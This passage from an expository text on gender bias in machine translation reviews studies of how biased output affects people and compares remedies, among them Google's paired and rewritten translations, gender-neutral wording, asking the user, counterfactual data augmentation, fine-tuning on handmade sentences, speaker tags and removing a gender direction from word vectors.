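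The same researchers studied repeated exposure using a task unrelated to gender. People estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, alongside a program that overestimated by about 25 points. Their own estimates became more biased the longer they worked with it, and they underestimated its influence on them. This makes a gradual effect on social beliefs more plausible, but opinions about doctors come from many sources besides one program.

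### From pictures to pronouns

Findings about gender bias in pictures may not apply to text. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) had 423 Americans search Google for either pictures or written descriptions of 22 occupations, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as guitars. Participants then rated each occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The picture group's ratings were, on average, 0.06 further from neutral than the control group's. The text group's ratings differed from the control group's by only 0.001.

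Participants in the text group mostly found descriptions with little or no gender in them, and the researchers partly attribute the result to this advantage of text. Their example is "The doctor administered the test", which doesn't reveal the doctor's gender. A translator that turns a genderless pronoun into "he" removes that advantage. Because the experiment compared pictures with ordinary English text, it is weaker evidence about the effect of text that assigns a gender in every sentence.

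Guilbeault and colleagues also looked separately at people who had picked a gendered description, whose ratings averaged 0.35 from neutral, compared with 0.41 for people who had picked a gendered picture of the same occupations. Words still appear to have a weaker effect than pictures, but participants chose their own descriptions, so those who picked gendered ones may already have had stronger opinions.

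Biased text can affect what people write. Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, asked 123 students in Bangladesh to write a career plan for a person described in a short biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students worked alone, some with a neutral AI assistant, and some with an assistant that had hidden instructions to suggest stereotyped careers. Students recommended a job dominated by the person's own gender in 45.0 per cent of essays written without AI, 39.0 per cent of those written with the neutral assistant and 71.4 per cent of those written with the biased one.

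Students who used the biased assistant also wrote fewer sentences about women's independence and achievements, while their descriptions of men hardly changed. Hossain and colleagues mention an earlier German-language study that found no such transfer, probably because its assistant showed no measurable bias.

These figures measure what students wrote with an assistant's help, not what they believed afterwards. The assistant's bias was also deliberate and much stronger than a stray pronoun, and a translation tool doesn't give career advice. None of these experiments had people read machine-translated pronouns, so the claim that "he is a doctor" changes a reader's view of doctors remains an inference. The effects on familiar jobs suggest that any influence from one sentence would be very small.

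### Is a wrong pronoun trivial?

A sceptic could reasonably conclude that the problem is minor. Someone who notices a wrong "he" can fix it, which in English may mean changing one word. Corrections in the post-editing study added an average of 19 seconds a sentence. People already estimate the share of women in most jobs fairly well, and searching for ordinary text did not measurably change their associations.

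One reply is that translation happens on an enormous scale. This argument works well for effort because time adds up, and an extra 19 seconds on each of a million sentences comes to about 5,300 hours. The errors also mostly go in one direction, so women's extra work is not balanced by an equal amount for men.

The argument from scale is weaker for effects on people's beliefs. According to *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups*, even a small bias can influence society when language models spread it through billions of interactions a day. The paper puts a typical effect in psychology at a correlation of about 0.10, which accounts for 1 per cent of the variation. But even if a billion people are affected, each person's beliefs change only slightly. These changes matter if the same person meets the bias often enough for them to add up, or if many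 decisions are so close that a slight preference settles them. Both are plausible, but the number of translations alone doesn't establish either.

Readers who cannot see or understand the source may be unable to correct a wrong pronoun. Correction is easy only for someone who knows that the pronoun is a guess and also knows the person. An English-speaking employer who runs a Turkish reference letter through a translator may know neither. The woman described in the letter could correct the mistake at once, but she may never see the translation. A wrong pronoun can also give the credit to somebody else, as in the promotion example from *Translate With Care*. These errors can do harm without changing the reader's general beliefs. Tests on invented sentences cannot show how often this happens in practice.

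People also disagree about whether a stereotype does harm when nobody loses time, money or an opportunity. Some think representational harm matters only when it leads to another harm, such as a woman not getting a job. On that view, the case against wrong pronouns rests mainly on the work of correcting them and the false information they give. The claim that they also affect hiring relies on experiments with pictures and hypothetical applicants.

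Others think it is wrong in itself for a widely used tool to keep presenting a profession as male, just as an insult is wrong even if no listener believes it. They can show the wrong by counting translations, without evidence about what readers believe. They have more difficulty deciding how serious it is. Calling a real woman "he" in her biography misdescribes her, while the same pronoun in a test sentence about no real person can at most contribute to the pattern of presenting the profession as male.

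Savoldi and colleagues avoid part of this dispute by treating poorer service for women as an allocative harm, whatever one thinks of stereotypes. This description fits the extra editing well, but it doesn't cover the misled reader or the woman in the reference letter, who may not have used the tool.

### Translations that return as training data

Uncorrected mistakes could also affect later systems. Developers train translation systems partly on translations from the web, where it isn't always clear whether a person or a machine produced them. If a machine's mistaken "el doctor" is included in the next training set, it becomes one more example of a male doctor.

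Suppose that people write "el doctor" in 80 per cent of Spanish sentences about a doctor and "la doctora" in the rest. A system that follows majority rule writes "el doctor" whenever the English leaves gender open. If such machine translations make up a share *m* of the sentences about doctors in the next collection, the masculine share becomes

0.8 × (1 − *m*) + *m*

With *m* at 20 per cent, the masculine share is 84 per cent. If machines still write 20 per cent of the sentences in later collections, the masculine share stays at 84 per cent, because people still write the rest in the old proportions. The bias grows further only if machines produce a larger share of the text or people start to imitate them.

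If the share of masculine examples rose from 80 to 84 per cent, the system would still translate "doctor" as "el doctor" whenever the English leaves gender open. The new errors would appear in sentences that identify the doctor as a woman. At 80 per cent, the default odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the masculine, and a clue such as "her" that multiplies the odds of the feminine by 5 is just enough to outweigh them. At 84 per cent, the default odds are 5.25 to 1, so the same clue is no longer enough and the system would begin to use the masculine for a woman it used to translate correctly.

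These numbers are invented. The real effect depends on how much of the training text is machine-translated, how many mistakes people correct before publishing, and how much machine-made text developers filter out. Later training can also offset a skew in the raw text, as it did in OLMo 3, which wrote about women more often after each stage. To show that the loop is already making translation systems more biased, researchers would need to measure the change across successive systems and separate it from these other influences.

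People's decisions may create a second feedback loop. Vlasceanu and Amodio searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of each of 52 countries, and found more men in the results for countries with greater gender inequality, a correlation of about 0.5. With their hiring experiment, they suggest a cycle in which an unequal society produces skewed results, which then lead people to make choices that keep it unequal. The correlation doesn't establish what causes the skew, and the hiring choices were hypothetical, so it is an inference that such choices lead to fewer women in real jobs.

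## Showing both genders, neither, or asking the user

A model that strongly favours "he" for doctors can still write "she is a doctor" if the software around it requests a feminine translation. Developers can therefore leave the learned associations in place and change only what the user sees. They can show both genders, choose wording that gives neither, ask the user, or look for evidence elsewhere in the text. Google began by showing both in December 2018, when, as Kuczmarski announced, the Google Translate website started translating "o bir doktor" as both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor".

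### Google's 2018 design

For single English words such as "surgeon", Google added gender labels to its dictionary and offered both feminine and masculine forms in French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. Turkish phrases and sentences needed a new system, which Johnson describes in three steps.

The system first detected whether the Turkish text left a person's gender unspecified. Turkish speakers often omit the pronoun "o", so the engineers could not just search for it. They had people rate thousands of Turkish examples as gender-neutral or not, then trained a neural network to make the same judgement. The network had to be fast because it added a step before translation.

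The next step produced a feminine and a masculine translation. Google had divided its training pairs into those with feminine words, those with masculine words and those with neither. In the gendered groups, it added a marker to the start of each source sentence to indicate the gender of the translation. The trained model produced the requested gender 99 per cent of the time, whichever gender it associated with the word "doktor". For each neutral sentence, the system requested a feminine translation, a masculine translation and, as a fallback, one without a marker.

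Finally, the system compared the two translations and displayed them only if each had the right gender and everything else was identical. In one of Johnson's examples, the system discards a pair because one version has "really" where the other has "actually", and the user gets only the fallback. This strictness is justified because, as *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* points out, differences in general wording or formality can themselves encode bias. Currey and colleagues, for example, had found that a model translated a sentence about a father almost correctly but the same sentence about a mother badly.

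But the strict check also rejected many usable pairs, and the system displayed both genders for only about 60 per cent of eligible sentences. The model generated the two translations independently, so they could differ in any word. Suppose, for illustration, that they agree on each word with a probability of 95 per cent. Two ten-word translations then have a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, chance of matching completely, and two twenty-word translations have a 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, chance. The chance of a complete match will fall with length in any system that generates the two versions separately.

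Google ran into this problem when it extended the design to more languages. In his 2020 post, Johnson reported that the system failed to show both genders for up to 40 per cent of eligible queries, mostly because of differences in wording unrelated to gender. Each new source language also needed its own detector, which took a lot of data to build.

### The 2020 design: translate once, then rewrite

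In April 2020 Google introduced a system that first produces an ordinary translation, then checks whether a neutral phrase in the source has become gendered. If so, a second model, called a rewriter, changes the translation to the other gender, and a final check confirms that nothing else has changed. Because the rewriter edits an existing translation, the two versions are much less likely to differ in unrelated words, such as "really" in one and "actually" in the other. The system also doesn't need a separate detector for gender-neutral text in Turkish or Finnish. Pronouns in those languages never show gender, so a "he" or "she" in the English is a sign that the translator may have added it.

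To train the rewriter, Google needed millions of sentence pairs that differed only in gender. No such collection was readily available, so the engineers made one by automatically swapping the pronouns in ordinary English text. Some pronouns have more than one counterpart. "Her" becomes "his" in "her car" but "him" in "I saw her", and "his" can become "her" or "hers". The program generated every candidate, and a language model trained on millions of English sentences chose the best one. For "She sold her car", the correct choice is "He sold his car", not "He sold him car". Google used the pairs in both directions and added variations in punctuation and capital letters to make the rewriter more robust. The finished rewriter produced the requested gender 99 per cent of the time.

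Google measured the improvement by how often each system made a gender choice that the source did not specify:

bias reduction = (old rate − new rate) / old rate

A fall from 90 to 45 per cent is therefore a reduction of 50 per cent. For translation into English, Johnson reported these results:

| Source language | 2018 design | 2020 design |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 60% | 95% |
| Hungarian | not offered | at least 90% |
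| Finnish | not offered | at least 90% |
| Persian | not offered | at least 90% |

The average precision was 97 per cent, which means that 3 in every 100 pairs were ones the system should not have displayed.

These are Google's own figures, and a later outside test was less favourable. Portillo-Palma and Alvarez-Vidal found that Google left gender open in 72 per cent of the Turkish film lines they tested in isolation. Film dialogue may be harder than the queries Google used, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

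The rewriter is also limited because Google made its training pairs by swapping pronouns, so it learns to change "she" but not "sister". Rarrick and colleagues found that gendered nouns sharply reduced even GPT-4's accuracy at this task. Spanish is harder, because a change of gender can affect articles, nouns and adjectives. When Google added English-to-Spanish in 2020, it used the older three-step approach.

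### What the main products show today

According to Google's help page in June 2026, users can get translations in both genders for single words in several languages, and for short phrases and sentences in fewer languages. The feature does not work with every Translate option. In 2020 Johnson wrote that Google planned to extend the work to whole documents. The help page covers nothing longer than a sentence, so a paragraph or an uploaded file apparently still gets only one version.

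Google lists the two versions alphabetically by label, so in English "feminine" comes before "masculine". A hurried user who copies the top line will now get "she" every time.

The phone app now also offers alternative phrasings and an "Ask" button for questions about context, according to TechYes' *Google Translate is using Gemini AI to offer alternative translations*. Users could presumably ask whether a pronoun is a guess, but most readers of "he is a doctor" have no reason to suspect that it is.

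Microsoft's Bing has shown pairs of feminine and masculine translations since March 2023 for English into Spanish, French and Italian. Microsoft's *Bing's gendered translations tackle bias in translation* (2023) describes a rewriting system built for languages in which many words must agree. The system first works out whom each pronoun refers to. In "The lawyer met her driver at the hotel lobby", "her" refers to the lawyer, so the lawyer is a woman and only the driver's gender is open. The system then generates several rewrites of its first translation, removes those that break grammatical agreement, and uses the translation model to score the rest. Microsoft's *Bing Search* gives the example of "our lawyer", translated as both "nuestra abogada" and "nuestro abogado".

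DeepL, a German company, instead asks the user through a feature called Clarify, which it announced in March 2025 (The Star, *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context*, 2025). General-purpose language models tend to give one version unless the user asks for more, as ChatGPT did in Portillo-Palma and Alvarez-Vidal's test.

### Neutral wording

A translator can avoid guessing by leaving gender out of the translation as well. English has singular "they" for this purpose, though it looks the same as the plural. In French even the plural pronouns show gender ("ils" and "elles"). *FairTranslate* gives "infirmier.ière" as an inclusive form of "nurse" and explains that the article, adjectives and pronouns that go with it must change too.

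Italian and Spanish translators often rephrase to avoid specifying gender. In Italian, "il maestro", a male teacher, can become "l'insegnante", which is the same for a man or a woman. "I miei colleghi", my colleagues, can become "le persone con cui lavoro", the people I work with. "Persone" is grammatically feminine whoever the people are, so it doesn't indicate their gender.

Piergentili and colleagues (2023), in *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?*, first tested whether readers would accept gender-neutral translations. They showed 98 people pairs of Italian translations, one gendered and one neutral. People preferred the neutral version in 42.5 per cent of responses, found the two equally good in 36.5 per cent, and preferred the gendered one in 21 per cent. Respondents accepted slightly longer rephrasings but were less keen on neutral versions that lost some of the meaning or changed the tone. The researchers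 suspect that some respondents favoured inclusive language on principle, so the survey may overstate how natural the sentences sound.

The team then built GeNTE, a test of 1,500 sentences from the European Parliament. Half state a person's gender and half leave it open, so a system fails if it makes every sentence neutral or always guesses a gender. Professional translators wrote a neutral Italian version of each sentence. Where the English left gender open, the neutral versions averaged 27 words, about 9 per cent more than the 24.7 of the original Italian versions.

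Neutral wording also works badly where the text gives a person's gender. One English sentence mentions a politician's sister who is a Commissioner. Two of the three translators could not write a neutral version, and the third replaced the reference to the sister with "a close family relationship" to a member of the Commission.

When Piergentili and colleagues gave DeepL and Amazon Translate 100 sentences that left gender open, the systems produced gendered translations for all but one. The usual quality scores give developers little reason to change this. COMET and two similar scores rated neutral translations as very slightly closer to a gendered human translation than to a neutral one. BLEU barely distinguished neutral translations from gendered ones, identifying only about 52 per cent of the neutral translations. A classifier the researchers trained for the purpose identified 87 to 89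 per cent.

Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, extended the test to Spanish, German and Greek. The extended test, mGeNTE, has 1,500 entries for each of the four languages. They gave five open language models four worked examples and told each model to label the English sentence as gendered or neutral before translating it. A translation counted as neutral only if it did not specify the gender of anyone in the sentence. GPT-4o judged most of the translations and agreed with human annotators 92 per cent of the time.

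The models labelled sentences well, with average F₁ scores from 0.88 to 0.94, and reliably produced the right gender when the English stated it. They were much worse at writing neutral translations, especially in Italian and Greek. In many combinations of model and language, the model gave a gendered translation to more than half of the sentences it had labelled neutral.

The researchers estimated how much each part of the input contributed to the output of Qwen 2.5 72B, the best model overall. The model's "neutral" label contributed about as much when the translation was gendered as when it was neutral. The label therefore did little to steer the wording, which may help explain why the model produced gendered translations after choosing "neutral". In models from 2026, Miao and colleagues found the same gap between detecting missing information and acting on it. The best remedy in the mGeNTE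 test was a prompt with detailed guidelines, which few ordinary users would write.

Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, examined 21 systems in three translation directions. They reported "a disappointing absence" of neutral translations, although a handful of systems switched to neutral wording.

Professional translators can lose meaning too. In mGeNTE, one translated "Pensioners are in favour" into Spanish as "Hay pensionistas que están a favor" ("There are pensioners who are in favour"). This avoids the masculine article "los" but makes a weaker claim.

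Some people use neither "he" nor "she" for themselves, so a neutral or newer pronoun may be the only correct one. In *What about em?*, Lauscher and colleagues (2023) tested how Google, Bing and DeepL handle "they" and newer English pronouns, such as the "em" of the title. When the systems translated the more established of these newer pronouns, 56 per cent of the results were gendered. When translating into English, the systems turned the Danish neutral pronoun "hen" into "he" about 72 per cent of the time and never into "they", which would have been correct. Because the users they surveyed did not agree on how systems should translate such pronouns, the researchers recommended letting users choose.

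### When a sentence mentions several people

Showing two versions works well for one person of unstated gender. Covering every combination for *n* such people takes 2*ⁿ* versions if each could be a man or a woman, which is 8 versions for three people and 1,024 for ten. If each person could also have a neutral form, the total is 3*ⁿ*, which is 27 versions for three people and 59,049 for ten.

*Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, a study mostly by Apple researchers, gives the example "The secretary was angry with the boss". Earlier systems offered at most two Spanish translations, one with two men and one with two women. A user who wanted a female secretary and a male boss, or the reverse, could not get either. The researchers' solution is to write one sentence with all the choices inside it:

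(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa)

Three independent choices would give eight sentences, but half would be ungrammatical, such as "El secretario estaba enojada", which gives a male secretary a feminine adjective. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* therefore trains the model to link each choice to an English word. The first two choices are both linked to "secretary", so they must change together, which leaves the four correct sentences. A user could then set each person's gender separately. The model produces the choices and their links as it translates, so the method adds no computation during translation.

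### Asking the user or finding evidence in the text

Clarify works between English and German and analyses the whole text before asking about anything unclear, according to DeepL's *Clarify*. Staff explain in DeepL's *How we made Clarify* that gender had been a common subject of complaints.

The team worried about overwhelming people with questions. A long contract might mention the same lawyer fifty times, so Clarify groups its questions to avoid repetition. Early prototypes were also too slow, taking 20 seconds to produce questions, while the released version takes about two. Clarify is available only to paying subscribers.

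Asking the user which gender is correct helps only if the user knows, and an employer reading a stranger's reference letter may not. A company that automatically translates thousands of customer reviews has nobody to ask.

The rest of the document may reveal a person's gender, and language models can often find it there, as ChatGPT did with Portillo-Palma and Alvarez-Vidal's film dialogue. Knowing what counts as evidence is difficult. In an English text, "her husband" establishes the person's gender, but in Ghosh and Caliskan's 2023 test, ChatGPT wrongly treated "cooks dinner" as establishing it too.

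First names fall somewhere between the two. *Gender, names and other mysteries* (2023) focuses on sentences with a named person and no reliable sign of gender, and argues that researchers have neglected such ambiguity given how common it is. Neither the scoring rules for mGeNTE nor the Apple researchers' guidelines count a name as evidence of gender. This protects people whose names suggest the wrong gender, but it also ignores a clue that most human translators would use. Ayşe is nearly always a woman's name in Turkish, and a reader who knows this would find it odd to be offered both "he" and "she". Other names, such as Deniz, are given to both men and women and don't help.

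### One biography, seven ways to translate it

The options are easier to compare on a short text:

"Deniz Kaya bir doktor. İzmir'de kardeşiyle yaşıyor. Hastaları onu seviyor."

In English, this means that Deniz Kaya is a doctor, lives in Izmir with a sibling, and has patients who love him or her. The Turkish doesn't specify either person's gender. An ordinary English version needs five gendered words: "he" or "she", "his" or "her", "brother" or "sister", then "his" or "her" again, and "him" or "her". If a system chose each word separately, it could produce 2⁵, or 32, different texts. Only four use Deniz's gender consistently, one for each combination of Deniz's gender and the sibling's.

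| Option | What the reader gets after the first sentence | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One guess | "He lives in Izmir with his brother. His patients love him." | May be wrong about either person, without warning |
| Two complete versions | One text with "he" and "brother", another with "she" and "sister" | Doubles the length and leaves out two of the four combinations |
| A choice for each person | One text with two settings | Needs a screen and somebody to make the choices |
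| Singular "they" | "They live in Izmir with their sibling. Their patients love them." | Unclear whether the patients are Deniz's or belong to both siblings |
| Rephrasing | "Deniz lives in Izmir with a sibling and is popular with patients." | "Popular" is weaker than "love", and two sentences become one |
| Asking the user | Two questions, then one text | Takes time, and the user may not know |
| Using the wider document | One text, if there is evidence elsewhere | These three sentences contain none, so it may fall back on a guess |

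A system that translates each sentence separately can do worse than any of these. It might write "He lives in Izmir with his brother. Her patients love her", and the reader would think the second sentence was about somebody else. Such mistakes can survive in otherwise good translations. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) had four language models translate short English texts into Arabic, Russian and Romanian. Pronouns in these texts help show how many people are involved, as in one about an architect who enjoys "her" day and discusses "her" career. High translation quality did not guarantee that readers could count the people correctly.

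Showing two whole versions of the biography avoids this inconsistency but makes the reader compare two texts to find five different words. For a page about ten people, it would also show only two of the 1,024 possible versions. A rewriter that only swaps pronouns would change "his brother" to "her brother", and the reader would take the sibling to be a man in both versions.

The best choice depends mainly on who is reading. If Deniz is translating the biography for a conference, asking two quick questions will produce a fluent and accurate text. An employer who receives the biography from a stranger can't answer those questions, so neutral wording is better, perhaps with a note that the Turkish doesn't give the gender. Showing two versions would also make it clear to the employer that the gender is unknown, which a single "he" hides.

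### Objections to neutral and paired translations

Neutral wording can hide women in a language that has long used masculine forms for everyone. Feminine forms such as "la doctora" make women in a profession visible, and replacing them with a phrase such as "medical staff" loses that visibility.

The strength of this objection depends on what the system would otherwise have written. If it would have made every doctor a man, neutral wording removes only masculine forms, some of which would have referred to women. The objection is stronger for nurses, since a system that usually writes "she" would now mention fewer women. It is strongest when the source says that the doctor is a woman, because neutral wording then deletes a fact. Some of the notes in Miao and colleagues' experiment lost stated details this way.

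Piergentili et al. and Savoldi et al. respond by limiting neutral wording to cases where gender is unknown or irrelevant, so half the sentences in each test state the person's gender. Savoldi et al. also stress that they don't prescribe neutral wording for everyone, and they distinguish it from newer forms that people use to make non-binary identities more visible. Limiting neutral wording in this way answers the objection about known women. It doesn't help somebody who wants readers to notice that women work in the profession, because many readers may still picture a man when they read about a doctor of unstated gender. Paired translations serve that aim better because every pair includes a feminine version, but they leave out anyone who is neither a man nor a woman. Rarrick et al. offer a third, neutral version for this reason.

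Paired translations are impractical without space and a reader who can look back and forth between them. A spoken translation that gave both versions would take twice as long, and a viewer has only a few seconds to read a subtitle. Written compromises such as "infirmier.ière" are also awkward to say aloud. Giving two versions also causes problems when software passes a translation straight to another program that expects one piece of text.

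Some of these cases have a simple solution. A speaker can state their gender once, before a talk begins, and the system can use it whenever it translates a sentence like "I am tired." A film is complete before anyone translates it, so a system can search the whole script for evidence of gender, and a human subtitler can usually see who is speaking.

Live speech about somebody else is the hardest case. The system may have to say the Italian word for "friend" before the speaker reveals whether the friend is a man or a woman, and it can't interrupt to ask. Neutral wording avoids a guess, but it can make the translation longer, by about 9 per cent in GeNTE, which would put it further behind the speaker.

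## Changing the training data or the model

A live interpreting system has no time to show two versions or ask a question, so its choice of gender depends on what it has learned. Developers can try to change what it has learned by altering the training data or the finished model. Deliberately over- and under-sampling the data, as Suresh and Guttag suggest, might help, but adding more text of the same kind will not.

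Suppose a collection contains 80 sentences about male doctors and 20 about female doctors. A developer can equalise the numbers by using each of the 20 four times, or by discarding 60 of the 80. Repetition makes the model depend heavily on the 20 sentences about women. Discarding sentences removes material from which the model would have learned other things about translation.

Training data can also be imbalanced when masculine and feminine words are about equally common. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, trained an English-to-Spanish system on 10 million sentence pairs from United Nations documents. The data had 1.1 sentences with masculine words for every one with feminine words, but many of the feminine words came from phrases like "violence against women" and few from descriptions of women at work. On WinoMT,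 where men and women are equally common, the system used masculine forms for more than six people for each one it translated as feminine.

### Swapping the gender in existing sentences

A developer can add a copy of each sentence to the training data with the gender reversed, so that "he is an engineer" is joined by "she is an engineer". Researchers call this counterfactual data augmentation. It keeps all the original text and balances the genders within each occupation. In English, a program can do most of the work by swapping words such as "he" and "she" or "man" and "woman".

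Many other languages need more changes. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) gives the Spanish example "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled). The feminine version, "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta", changes four of the six words. A program that changed only the noun would produce an ungrammatical sentence, and a model trained on many such sentences would learn bad Spanish.

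Their method analyses the grammar of the sentence, changes the gender of one noun, works out which other words must change to agree with it, and writes their new forms. In Spanish, it found about 74 per cent of the other words that needed a new gender, compared with 51 per cent for a simple set of rules. It has trouble with phrases like "un ingeniero y escritor" (an engineer and writer), because it can't tell that both nouns refer to the same person.

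Even with these mistakes, adding the swapped sentences to the training data reduced stereotyping in language models. The researchers trained models in Spanish, French, Italian and Hebrew, then compared the probabilities of phrases such as "el ingeniero bueno" and "la ingeniera buena" (the good engineer, masculine and feminine). By this measure, stereotyping fell by a factor of 2.5 on average, with no loss of grammaticality.

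Training a translation system is harder still, because a developer has to change the same person's gender in both languages. Saunders and Byrne swapped the gendered words in the English sentences and had their existing system translate the results. Further training on the original and swapped sentences together raised WinoMT accuracy in German from 60.1 to 64.0 per cent, but lowered it in Hebrew from 51.3 to 48.3. The method relies on a biased system for the new translations. If that system translates a swapped sentence about a woman engineer with a masculine noun, training on the new pair reinforces the error that the developer wants to remove.

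### Retraining on 388 simple sentences

Saunders and Byrne had much more success with a tiny set of examples. They wrote two sentences for each of 194 occupations, such as "The engineer finished his work" and "The engineer finished her work". They translated these by machine, checked the translations by hand, and fine-tuned their already trained systems on the resulting pairs. The fine-tuning took minutes on a single graphics processor, while training on the swapped sentences took hours.

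The table shows general translation quality, measured in BLEU, and the percentage of WinoMT sentences with the right gender.

| System | German BLEU | German accuracy | Spanish BLEU | Spanish accuracy | Hebrew BLEU | Hebrew accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7 | 60.1 | 27.8 | 49.6 | 23.8 | 51.3 |
| Original and swapped sentences | 42.5 | 64.0 | 27.7 | 52.8 | 23.8 | 48.3 |
| 388 sentences, stopped early | 40.8 | 78.3 | 26.7 | 68.6 | 22.9 | 65.7 |
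| 388 sentences, trained for longer | 36.5 | 85.3 | 25.3 | 72.4 | 22.5 | 72.6 |
| 388 sentences, with a penalty | 42.2 | 74.2 | 27.2 | 67.8 | 23.3 | 65.2 |
| Retrained system chooses only the gender | 42.5 | 81.7 | 27.7 | 68.4 | 23.6 | 63.8 |

With early stopping, accuracy rose by 14 to 19 points and BLEU fell by 1 or 2. Longer training increased accuracy further but lowered the German system's BLEU by 6.2 points. The 388 sentences are short and nearly identical, and as the model's parameters change to fit them, it loses some of what it had learned from millions of varied sentences, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Only 11 or 12 per cent of the original training pairs contained a gendered English word such as "she" or "man", so most of the sentences whose translations get worse are ones that the gender training could do little to improve.

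One way to limit the damage is to penalise changes to the numbers that matter most for ordinary translation. This method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a term to the usual training penalty:

new penalty = usual penalty + λ × sum of *F*ⱼ(θⱼ − θⱼ⁰)²

Here θⱼ⁰ is one of the model's numbers before fine-tuning, θⱼ is its current value, and *F*ⱼ is an estimate of its importance for the original task. The setting λ controls the strength of the whole term. If *F*ⱼ is 10, a change of 0.1 adds 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 to the sum. If *F*ⱼ is 0.1, a change of 1 adds the same amount. Training therefore mostly changes the numbers that matter least for the original task. This reduced the loss in translation quality to about half a BLEU point in each language, but it also made the gain in German smaller.

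The other method uses both systems. The original system translates the sentence, and a program lists versions of that translation that differ only in gender, such as "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin" for "the doctor". The retrained system then picks the most probable version, so it can't change the rest of the sentence. This method kept most of the gain in German and Spanish and a little over half in Hebrew, and lowered the BLEU score by at most 0.2 points.

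The second method also works on translations from systems whose internals the researchers can't see. When they applied it to the 2019 output of commercial systems, Google's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 80.0 per cent in German and from 53.1 to 68.9 per cent in Spanish. The trade-off between bias and quality can therefore be reduced, because much of it comes from ordinary fine-tuning, which changes everything a model does in order to correct a few words.

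Some of the improvement came from vocabulary. The handmade sentences include many of the occupations in WinoMT, so the systems may have learned feminine job titles they had rarely seen. When Saunders and Byrne removed those occupations, the gain fell from 18 to 11 points in German and from 14 to 5 in Hebrew. The systems had still learned something that carried over to occupations missing from the handmade sentences, but developers who want reliable results should include the occupations their users will mention.

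Later researchers have replaced the templates with more natural text. According to the 2021 survey *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation*, Costa-jussà and de Jorge fine-tuned a system on natural sentences with a balance of men and women, and mixed in general text so that the system would forget less of what it had already learned.

All 388 sentences contain "his" or "her", so a model trained on them mainly learns to use the pronoun to determine gender. Saunders and Byrne say they do not address sentences like "The doctor had been busy", where nothing in the text indicates the doctor's gender.

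### Telling the system who is speaking

Sometimes a sentence omits a person's gender but the developer knows it. Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019), in *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a system on the proceedings of the European Parliament, which record who gave each speech. Men had spoken 67 per cent of the sentences in the English–French collection. The researchers tagged the start of every English sentence with the speaker's gender, as in "FEMALE Madam President, as a...". Google's 2018 design also used a marker, but to request a feminine or masculine translation.

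With the tag, "I am happy" from a woman can become "je suis heureuse" instead of the masculine "je suis heureux". BLEU for French rose from 37.8 to 39.3. In sentences with "I", it rose by 1.25 points for women and 0.66 for men. Scores for Italian and Danish improved slightly, Spanish did not change significantly, and Finnish fell by half a point. The tagged system still made mistakes, such as using a masculine word for "embarrassed" when the speaker was a woman.

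The tag also affected the choice of words, which may reintroduce a stereotype. Vanmassenhove and colleagues found that men in the parliament used "crois" (believe) more often than women did, while both used "pense" (think) about equally. The researchers note that "crois" expresses more confidence. A system that learns this difference could make a woman's statement sound more tentative in French than in English, even though she wanted only the right adjective endings.

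Tags don't help much with text about other people. One tag per sentence can't describe a female doctor and a male nurse, and somebody has to supply the gender. In speech, a system can try to infer gender from the voice, but the guess may be wrong. The system in *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) can therefore follow either the voice or a gender set in advance. The second option matters for transgender and non-binary people and for children. To allow this choice, GPT-4 rewrote the training translations in both genders, for male and female speakers alike.

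### Removing a direction from word vectors

A more ambitious remedy is to find where a model stores gender and delete it. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, tried this with word vectors learned from Google News. They took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, and found the direction that the differences had most in common. Call this direction *g*, with a length of 1. The part of a word's vector *w* that lies along it is

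*w*_g = (*w* · *g*) *g*

where *w* · *g* is the sum of the products of matching numbers. To neutralise a word, subtract *w*_g from *w* and rescale what remains to a length of 1.

Suppose vectors have only two numbers and *g* is (1, 0), with "she" at (1, 0) and "he" at (−1, 0). Let *w*, the vector for "nurse", be (0.6, 0.8). Then *w* · *g* is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, so *w*_g is (0.6, 0). Subtracting it from *w* leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) after rescaling. Before the change, "nurse" had a similarity of 0.6 to "she" and −0.6 to "he". Now it has a similarity of 0 to both. If "engineer" started at (−0.6, 0.8), it also ends at (0, 1).

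Bolukbasi and colleagues did not change words such as "queen" and "father", because these are gendered by definition. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" would be equally close to both. This can remove useful distinctions. For example, "grandfather" can also mean to exempt existing cases from a regulation, a meaning "grandmother" doesn't have.

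In the two-number example, "nurse" and "engineer" become identical because nothing else distinguishes them. The real vectors have 300 numbers. Suppose each vector has three, with "nurse" and "receptionist" at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "captain" at (−0.6, 0, 0.8). Removing the first number and rescaling puts "nurse" and "receptionist" at (0, 1, 0) and "captain" at (0, 0, 1). None of them is now closer to "she" than to "he", but the two jobs associated with women still share a vector, far from that of the job associated with men.

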